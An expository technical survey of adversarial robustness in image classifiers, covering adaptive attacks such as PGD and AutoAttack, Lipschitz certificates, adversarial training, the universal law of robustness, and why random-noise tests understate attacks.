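# Adversarial robustness of smoothness-regularised networks and kernel models under adaptive attack

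## Background: smooth models and attackers who know the defence

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, because a small change to a picture is easy to define and for a person to check. One long-standing proposal is to make the model smooth, so that a small change to the input can change the output only a little. An attacker restricted to small changes should then find it hard to change the model's answer. Methods based on this idea include training penalties, limits on a network's weights, kernel methods and image filters, and they differ a good deal in what they guarantee.

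An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by an attacker to make a model err. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person. GoogLeNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

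### Budgets, margins and two kinds of accuracy

The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, where each image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Two budgets are usual there, 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets every number change by about 3% of its range, and 0.5 in ℓ2. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 makes a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget does, however, allow a single number to change by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Because each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids,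 the designer of a defence has to state which one it is for.

A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right, and an attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative. Most arguments for smoothness rest on comparing the margin at an image with the largest amount by which a perturbation within the budget could reduce it.

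Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. It is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. Certified robust accuracy is a lower limit, because it counts only the correctly classified images for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the classification. One network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of published defences, has both figures at a budget of 8/255: 32.64% under attack and 32.24% certified. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 points. The same network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which gives some idea of how much ordinary accuracy can be lost in making a network certifiable at this budget. Nearly all the other networks on the leaderboard have only a figure for accuracy under attack.

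### How attacks work, and what it means to adapt one

An attacker who can inspect the network can compute its input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the image. (The loss is the quantity that training makes small; it is high when the answer is wrong.) For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget the best choice is therefore to move every number by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

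x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the one-step attack that produced the gibbon label. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead moves a distance ε along the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the one-step attack shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack made a shallow linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of test images and a deeper network 89.4%.

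Real networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient changes as the image moves away from its starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore recomputes the gradient at each step. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small signed step, clips every pixel value back to within ε of its original value, and repeats, typically for ten to a few hundred steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up well for their own CIFAR-10 network, since later, stronger attacks reduced its robust accuracy only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

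PGD is not a reliable test of every defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness results to two faults in the attack. PGD uses a fixed step size, so it cannot adjust when progress stalls. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, also has a gradient that vanishes when the network is very confident, and a designer can cause this by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which changes none of the network's decisions. Against one 2019 defence, the network still classified 79.67% of images correctly under an attack on cross-entropy, but only 41.16% when the same attack used a loss unaffected by rescaling.

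AutoAttack is their remedy. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- PGD with an automatic step size on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure on the rescaling-proof loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image.

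Croce and Hein ran an ensemble of four attacks on 49 published deterministic models, counting an image as robust only if all four attacks failed on it. For 48 of the models, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

AutoAttack, however, runs the same way against every defence, and its designers offered it as a minimum test. An adaptive attack, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, is one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about it and limited only by the budget. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, even though nearly all had come with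 an adaptive evaluation by their designers. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

In a recent example from RobustBench, the improvements that MeanSparse produced on two networks were due to gradient masking, where misleading gradients hide adversarial perturbations that still exist. MeanSparse is an add-on that flattens small variations in the internal features of an already robust network. Adding it to the strongest network on the leaderboard raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. The flattening step gives an attacker poor gradients, so evaluators adapted the attack by keeping the step when computing the network's output but replacing it with a well-behaved substitute when computing the gradient. Robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. On the second network,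 MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%.

### What "smooth" refers to

Writers on this subject use "smooth" for at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

The weakest smoothness condition is a small input gradient at the data. A training penalty can enforce this at the training images but doesn't constrain the gradient between them. For example, the function could be shaped like a staircase with a step centred on each training point, flat at every point and very steep in between. A small Lipschitz constant K rules this out because the outputs for any two inputs can differ by at most K times the distance between them. Together with the margin, K also gives a robustness certificate.

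Low curvature means that the gradient changes slowly as the input moves, so a linear approximation stays accurate. It does not limit how steep the function is. A linear function has zero curvature but can be arbitrarily steep, and the linear classifier that erred on 99.9% of digits had zero curvature. Low curvature does ensure that if the slope is small at an image, it stays small nearby.

The last property, a small RKHS norm, comes from kernel models. A kernel model predicts by comparing a new input with its training points. Its output is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), a sum over training points xᵢ in which the kernel k measures similarity and training sets the weights αᵢ. The common Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by a length scale. The RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) is the set of functions that a kernel can build. The RKHS norm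 measures the size of the whole function, and its square is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). If the model must output +1 at one training point and −1 at another, the squared norm is 2/(1 − k), where k is the similarity of the two points. This is about 2 if the points are far apart and 200 if their similarity is 0.99. A small norm therefore rules out abrupt changes over short distances.

The norm of a kernel's function space has also been useful for studying neural networks, although they are not kernel models in the ordinary sense. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon and colleagues, 2018) treats convolutional networks as approximate members of such a space and shows that gradient penalties, limits on the size of weight matrices and even adversarial training are all ways of controlling the norm. Nobody can compute the norm exactly for a network, so the paper uses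 upper and lower bounds.

The ambiguity that causes the most confusion is in the word "smoothing", which can apply to the image or to the classifier. An image is a function from positions to brightness, and a low-pass filter smooths it by making neighbouring pixels more alike. The classifier is a function from whole images to scores, and smoothing it means giving neighbouring images similar scores. Blurring the image does not in general smooth the classifier. If B is the blur and f the classifier behind it, a perturbation δ reaches f as Bδ. The blur nearly removes a fine checkerboard pattern, but a gentle brightening from left to right passes through almost unchanged, and f responds to it as steeply as before. Randomised smoothing smooths the classifier by classifying many noisy copies of the input and taking a majority vote. Every copy is grainier than the original, but the vote shares change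 only gradually from one image to the next.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Adversarial training is the defence that smooth models have to beat, though it does not rely directly on smoothness itself. For each training image, it considers the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause, and it chooses the network's weights to minimise the average of these losses. In practice, PGD approximates the largest loss by perturbing the current batch of images at each training step, and the network learns from the perturbed versions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way using their one-step attack, which cut its error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD and stated the problem in its present form.

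Progress since then has come largely from scale. The highest RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The network was trained partly on 300 million synthetic images and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Such training, with ten PGD steps per update, takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a small network trained with a faster method. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the final layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares distances to class averages, and measured a gain of 2.3 points on a quarter of the test set. Wang designed an attack specifically for the new layer and warned that a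 naive test would give a false sense of security. After MeanSparse, it seems wise to wait for someone else to attack the modified network before treating its result as the new benchmark.

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 79 million parameters | 93.11% | 71.59% |
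| Bartoldson and colleagues, largest network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wang, new final layer, quarter of the test set | 91.9% | 76.4% |

The highest achievable accuracy on attacked images is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They also examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified and judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Their human viewers would have scored about 90% on the full attacked test set, assuming they correctly classified every image that the network did. There were only three viewers, all from the research team, so the agreement with the predicted plateau is suggestive at best.

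Adversarial training also comes without a proof, and its protection is specific to the perturbations used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists poor transfer to other kinds of attack as one of the method's standing weaknesses. It also notes that the certificates from randomised smoothing typically cover changes too small for the eye to detect.

Defences also reduce clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly. The table understates this loss, at about one point for the best network, because the undefended network in the first row is old and fairly small. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary counterparts and found an average loss of 7.6 points against networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 points against the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%. More than half of the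 models were compared with a related design rather than an exact match, but the average loss among exact matches was similar, at 7.9 points. The ten most robust models do better, averaging 93.65% on clean images, but they still make roughly twelve times as many mistakes on these images as the best ordinary classifier.

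## How a limit on slope becomes a limit on the attacker

A Lipschitz constant and a margin together determine a distance within which no attacker can change a classifier's answer. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the function that maps an image to its class scores, using ℓ2 distance for both images and scores. Let m be the margin at the image under attack.

1. A perturbation δ changes the scores by some vector Δ. By the definition of L, the length of Δ is at most L‖δ‖₂.
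2. For a wrong class to win, the gap between its score and the correct class's score has to close. A change of fixed length closes the gap fastest when it lowers the correct score and raises the wrong one by equal amounts, and the gap then shrinks by √2 times that length. The perturbation can therefore shrink the gap by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂.
3. Every gap starts at m or more, so none can close while √2·L‖δ‖₂ is below m.

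The certified radius follows:

no perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2·L) changes the predicted class.

Tsuzuku and colleagues built a training method on this condition in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). To guarantee a radius c, they required a margin of at least √2·cL at the training images. The √2 is needed because L limits the change in the list of scores as a whole, so an attacker can still push two scores in opposite directions. If the margin itself can be shown to have Lipschitz constant L, the guaranteed radius increases to m/L. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the version for any ℓp norm, in which √2 becomes 2^(1−1/p), or 2 for ℓ∞.

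Suppose L is 1 and a network scores an image 3.1 for "cat", 1.9 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 1.2 and the certified radius is 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A second image with a margin of 0.6 has a radius of 0.42, so it is not certified at that budget. It may still be safe, because the network may be much flatter around that image than L allows.

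Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the first margin to 12 and L to 10 but leaves the radius at 0.85. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore points out that a small L is uninformative without the margin. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) uses the same reasoning to explain why one form of defensive distillation fails. That defence raises the temperature, a constant by which the network's last layer divides the scores before converting them to probabilities. The slopes become smaller, but the probabilities also become more equal, so the margin shrinks too.

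### The cost of changing norms

The certificate holds in the norm that L refers to, and converting it to another norm can greatly shrink the guaranteed radius. If an ℓ∞ attacker changes all d numbers in an image by ε, the perturbation has ℓ2 length ε√d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 guarantee of 36/255 covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The guarantee does cover one-step changes to any 1,295 of the 3,072 numbers.

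Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget this way would take an ℓ2 radius about twelve times as large. The conversion gets worse for larger images. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 numbers, the same ℓ2 radius of 36/255 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.09/255.

The factor √d is a worst case that occurs when the perturbation is spread evenly over the image, as it is in a signed gradient step. A designer can avoid the conversion by bounding the slope against ℓ∞ changes directly. The relevant slope is then the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient, which can be up to √d times the gradient's Euclidean length. The direct bound therefore helps mainly when the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels.

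### The slope at one image

L is the steepest slope anywhere, including regions that no real image comes near. Finlay and Oberman derived a second bound that uses the slope at the image itself. They take the loss ℓ(x) to be minus the margin, so that an attack succeeds when the loss rises above zero. For any perturbation v of size at most ε,

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + ω(ε).

The middle term is what an attacker gains if the loss is exactly linear. The starred norm is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. For ℓ∞ it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and for ℓ2 it is the gradient's ordinary length. The last term, ω(ε), is the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed the linear approximation, over all images and all perturbations within the budget. If the model is twice differentiable, ω(ε) is at most on the order of ε² times the greatest curvature.

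An image is safe if its margin is larger than the sum of the last two terms. L gave no certificate for the second image above, which has a margin of 0.6. If the gradient there has length 0.4, the linear term at a budget of 0.5 is 0.2, and the image is safe as long as the remainder is below 0.4. This is hard to establish because nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for any but the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling and fitting a distribution to the largest values, and they describe the resulting bounds as heuristic.

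Gradient penalties act only on the middle term, and only at the training images, so they may not limit how much the output changes nearby. Consider the function f(x) = tanh((x − 0.1)/0.01), with the sign of f as the predicted class and x = 0 as a training point. At x = 0 the output is almost exactly −1 and the slope is about 0.0000008, so a penalty on the squared slope there would be practically zero. But the output crosses zero at x = 0.1, where the slope is 100, and reaches 0.96 by x = 0.12. Between x = 0 and x = 0.12, the linear forecast of the change is one ten-millionth, while the true change is 1.96. A curvature penalty at x = 0 would not help either, because the curvature is below 0.0002 there and peaks at about 7,700 further along.

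The slope at the point suggests that the point is safe when it is not, whereas the global bound guarantees a radius that is correct but far too small. With L = 100 and an output of size 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.01, but the nearest change of sign is 0.1 away.

### The universal law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a limit on how small L can be in a model that also fits its training data. The limit depends on the number of training examples n, the number of inputs per example d, and the number of adjustable parameters p. The theorem rests on three assumptions.

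- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The labels contain some noise, meaning that the input does not completely determine the label.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.

Under isoperimetry, every function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most of the data. The probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant of the distribution. Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 satisfy this bound, as do uniform inputs on a sphere. With d = 3,072, L = 1 and c = 1, the probability of a deviation of 0.2 or more is below 10⁻²⁶.

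The theorem states that, with high probability, every model in the class whose training error is clearly below the noise level has

L ≥ roughly √(nd/p).

The "roughly" covers logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far the model's training error falls below the noise level. Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, or about nd if L must be of order one.

The proof is simplest when the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the model fits them perfectly. Consider a fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L. Its values cluster around their average, which cannot be close to both +1 and −1, so f takes at least one of these values with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. To fit the data, f must take that rare value at about half of the n points, which has a probability of about exp(−nd/L²). In a class of N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at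 most about N·exp(−nd/L²), which is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L². A class with p bounded parameters behaves like a finite class with log N close to p, so p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p). For imperfect fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that a training error below the noise level requires predictions that correlate with the noise, and then apply the same argument to that correlation.

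The law is close to the best possible. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are far apart, so one can place a smooth bump of the right height on each training point and add them up. The sum fits every label with L of order one and uses n(d + 1) parameters.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 1.5 million parameters that fits label noise would have L of at least 10, and reducing this lower bound to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke prefer to use an effective dimension instead of the pixel count, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For the MNIST digits they assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which would require 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and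 reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, which has about 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹.

Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and the proven constants justify their caution. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) derives a version of the law with explicit but unoptimised constants. For the network with 1.5 million parameters, even with the most favourable values for everything else, the formula guarantees only that L is at least about 0.01. The law describes how slope scales with size, but it does not give a usable number for a particular network.

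### Versions with weaker assumptions

The law began as a conjecture about two-layer networks. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proposed that a network with k neurons needs L of order √(n/k) to fit n random labels, so a smooth fit takes about one neuron per example. This agrees with the universal law, since such a network has about kd parameters. The conjecture allowed weights of any size, but Bubeck and Sellke had to bound them, and they built three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law.

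Shmalo (2026) proved the two-layer case up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. A two-layer ReLU network is linear except at kinks along flat boundaries. Crossing a kink changes the slope by the weight of that kink, and in a function with Lipschitz constant L this change cannot exceed 2L. A small L therefore keeps the effective weights small, even if the weights stored in the network are large.

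Isoperimetry is harder to justify for real images. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped this assumption and proved two bounds for any data in a bounded region. The first is √(n/p), which lacks the factor of d because arbitrary data need not concentrate more tightly as the dimension grows. The second is of order n^(1/d) and holds for a model of any size, since packing more noisy points into a bounded region forces points with different labels close together. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and even with 40 effective dimensions it is only 1.3. The second bound matters when n is exponentially large in d, which is not the case for images.

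Wu and colleagues suggest that a parameter count close to n may therefore be enough for a smooth fit, and they mention 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters for ImageNet, about a thousandth of Bubeck and Sellke's figure. The √(n/p) bound is consistent with this but does not prove it, because a lower limit on L cannot show that a smooth model of that size exists. Which estimate is more accurate depends on whether images are concentrated in the way isoperimetry requires, and neither paper shows whether they are.

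Peter keeps the factor of d in the law when the inputs concentrate less tightly than Gaussians, when they come from a mixture of very different sources, and when successive examples depend on each other as in a Markov chain. For models with K outputs, the bound on L is weaker by a factor of √K (about 3 for ten classes), unless the noise is independent of the input. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law from squared error to Bregman divergences, a family that includes common classification losses.

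Von Berg and colleagues replaced L in the law with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is closer to what concerns an attacker. If p is at least n and a classifier makes clearly fewer errors on its training data than any classifier in its class can make on new data, its average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With p near n this is about 1/√d, and keeping the distance from shrinking as d grows takes about nd parameters. The proof covers finite collections of classifiers, and a related measure based on score margins extends it to networks with continuous weights. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances, although many individual images can lie close to the boundary even when the average is large.

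### What the law leaves open

The law applies to models that fit noise. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that it does not cover a model whose training stops when its error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. If the labels had no noise, a small smooth model could in principle fit them perfectly.

A large L means only that the function is steep between some pair of inputs, which may be far from any image that matters, so it does not by itself show that an attack exists. Bubeck and Sellke also note that no similar law holds for the average slope, because a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. The tanh function illustrates this in one dimension. Das and colleagues list finding a law for local slopes as an open problem.

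Having enough parameters does not make a model smooth. Peter cites a 2023 analysis of random-feature models by Bombari and colleagues. In these models, the first layer is random and only the last is trained. In the setting analysed, they remained sensitive to perturbations however many parameters they had.

Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the law and accuracy on attacked test data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, provide part of an answer. Let R be the model's mean squared error on clean training data and ε the attacker's budget. Moving an input by ε changes the prediction by at most Lε, so the error on attacked training data is at most (√R + Lε)². On new data, no model can have an error below the noise level σ². The gap between test and training error under attack is therefore at least

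σ² − (√R + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16, so a smooth model that fits noise will look more robust on its training data than it is. The bound on the gap is largest when ε is zero, so it reflects ordinary overfitting that persists under attack and does not isolate any harm the attack adds. More and colleagues then derive a lower limit on L of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu and colleagues found without an attacker. When they consider only functions with a small error, the limit does depend on the attacker's budget.

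### The loss that no method can avoid

All the bounds so far concern the smoothness of the model. The function being learned may also vary with the input, which limits how accurate any training method can be under attack. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, calculated that limit for regression, where the task is to predict a number. In their setting, the training data are clean apart from noise in the labels. The attacker then moves each new input by up to ε, and the loss compares the prediction at the moved input with the true value at the original one.

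They describe the target function by its Hölder smoothness β. For β up to 1, moving the input a distance r changes the target by at most a constant times r^β, so β = 1 means that the target is Lipschitz. Larger values mean that it also has well-behaved derivatives. For squared error, the smallest worst-case loss that any method can guarantee is of order

ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The second term is the usual statistical error, which shrinks with more data. The first term is due to the attacker, and more data does not reduce it. Greater smoothness reduces it only until β reaches 1, after which it stays at ε², because a function with many derivatives can still have a substantial slope. The following values omit constants and are for two-dimensional inputs, 10,000 examples and an attack budget of 0.1.

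| Smoothness β of the target | Loss due to the attacker | Statistical error | Budget at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.046 |

An attacker whose budget is below the value in the last column does not change the order of the loss. That threshold is highest at β = 1. It then falls as β rises, because the attacker's term stays fixed while the statistical error shrinks.

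Peng and Yang also constructed a method that achieves the optimal rate. It divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial to the data around the centre of each. When the attacker's budget is large, the fitting window widens in proportion to it, so that the fit smooths over the distance an attacker can move an input. A low average error on clean data would not be enough to ensure low error under attack, since a model can be badly wrong at isolated points that random test inputs almost never hit but an attacker can reach.

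The limit is a worst case over all target functions of a given smoothness. In image classification, the correct label normally stays the same under any perturbation within the attacker's budget, so the attacker's term could be far smaller or even zero.

Fitting the noise in the training labels adds further loss under attack. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied methods that match every training label to within a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation. Some of these methods are as good as any when there is no attacker, but under attack they all incur an extra loss of order nε^d, which is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. Once that number is of order one, more data no longer drives the loss to zero, and once it exceeds about log n, the loss grows with the size of the training set. This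 happens because each noisy label creates a spike in the fitted function, and more examples put more spikes within reach.

In one simulation with 80 training points, an ordinary local polynomial had a median squared error of 0.072 on clean inputs, and a method that fitted every label exactly had 0.093. When the attacker could move inputs by 0.05 on an interval of length 4, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827.

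Peng and Yang conclude that networks which nearly fit their training labels cannot be optimally robust, whatever their architecture. This seems to conflict with the universal law, which leaves room for a large model to fit noise smoothly, but the two results describe different situations. The universal law is most informative in high dimensions, where training points are far apart, while Peng and Yang hold the dimension d fixed and increase the number of training points n until every neighbourhood contains many noisy ones. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and an attack budget of ε = 0.5, nε^d is about 10⁻⁹²⁰, far too small for this to happen. Their result therefore matters for images only to the extent that images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels.

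## Why resisting random noise is weaker than resisting an attacker

A common test of smoothness is to add random noise to an image and check whether the model's answer changes. The test takes little compute, but random noise does far less damage than a perturbation of the same size that an attacker chooses, and the difference grows with the number of input dimensions. Images have so many dimensions that a network can withstand almost all random noise of a given size and still fail against every attack of that size.

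### The gap for a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and picks a class by the score's sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε points δ along w, which changes the score by ε‖w‖. A random perturbation of length ε points in no particular direction, and only its component along w matters. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so each of the d components has an average square of 1/d. The typical change in the score is therefore

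ε‖w‖ / √d.

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a random step moves the score about 55 times less than an attacker's step of the same length. An attacker with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can easily move an image across a decision boundary 0.1 away. A random perturbation of length 0.5 typically moves the image only 0.009 towards or away from the boundary. Its chance of crossing is below 10⁻²⁸, so no feasible number of random trials would find the error. At a length of 5.5, about 16% of random perturbations would cross.

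Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this √d gap for linear classifiers and gave an example in which accuracy does not reveal it. Each image contains either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small constant a in the vertical-line images, and darker by a in the others. A linear classifier can ignore the lines, add up all the pixels and get every image right, but each image is then a distance of a√d from the decision boundary. If the images are 50 × 50 and a is 0.002, that distance is 0.1, and an attacker can cover it by changing each pixel by an invisible 0.002. Random noise would need a length of about 5 to reach the boundary.

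Under an ℓ∞ budget, the gap between noise and attack depends on how the weights are spread. An attacker's signed step changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, while uniform noise between −ε and ε on every pixel changes it by roughly ε‖w‖₂. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) showed that the ratio of the two effects is of order √d for a typical w in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is about 44 if w points in a random direction. A classifier that uses a single pixel has a ratio of 1, so noise does nearly as much harm as an attacker could.

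Their results also explain why networks tolerate coarse rounding of pixel values. On ImageNet, VGG-19 usually gave a photograph the same label when only eight brightness levels were left. Plain rounding to eight levels changes each pixel value by up to about 16/255, twice the usual attack budget for CIFAR-10.

### Curved boundaries and partly random attacks

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, and curvature can remove the gap or widen it. If the region a network classifies correctly is a ball centred on the image, the boundary is equally far away in every direction, and random noise is as harmful as an attack. If instead the only errors lie in a small ball next to the image, an attacker can move the image straight into it, but random noise of any length will almost never land there.

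*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out how flat the boundary must be for the linear result to hold. It also covers partly random attacks, in which the attacker may choose any perturbation within a randomly drawn m-dimensional subspace. This is an ordinary attack when m = d, while m = 1 restricts the attacker to one random line. A random subspace retains about m/d of the squared length of w, so for a linear classifier the shortest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times the distance r to the boundary.

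For a curved boundary, they fit balls against it from both sides and define the curvature κ as 1 divided by the radius of the smallest ball needed anywhere. The √(d/m) rule holds up to constant factors, with high probability, if

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d),

where ζ₂ is a constant that depends on m and on the required probability. It is close to 1 once m reaches a few hundred. For a tenth of the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the balls must have a radius of roughly 50 to 65 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction, d/m is 3,072 and ζ₂ is also much larger, so the theorem applies only to boundaries that are almost perfectly flat.

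κ is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so the better evidence is a direct test of the prediction. For four networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest successful perturbation of each of 1,000 images, both in the full space and in random subspaces. When the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the rule predicts that the smallest perturbation within it will be 10 times as large as in the full space. The measured averages were between 10.4 and 11.0 times. The boundaries also looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except where the regions of three or more classes meet.

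The square root makes partly random attacks effective. An attacker who controls 31 random directions out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum size. For an ImageNet photograph, the ratio is about 390 with one random direction and 120 with ten. Fawzi and colleagues also built a perturbation from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. These patterns spanned about 1/228 of the dimensions, yet combining them made a network label the image "pineapple", with a perturbation too faint to see. Limiting an attacker to a few directions therefore gives weak protection unless the designer knows that the network is insensitive to those directions.

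Franceschi and colleagues obtained similar results under the weaker assumption that the boundary lies between two parallel planes near its closest point to the image. They also allowed the noise to be stronger in some directions than in others. If the total variance of the noise is fixed, the gap depends on how much of it lies along w, and disappears if all of it does. Noise tests are therefore informative about attacks only to the extent that the noise covers the network's sensitive directions.

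### What errors under noise reveal

The size of noise is usually given as σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each number. Its total length is about σ√d. When a linear classifier receives Gaussian noise, its score varies with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the probability of error μ and the distance D to the boundary determine each other:

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

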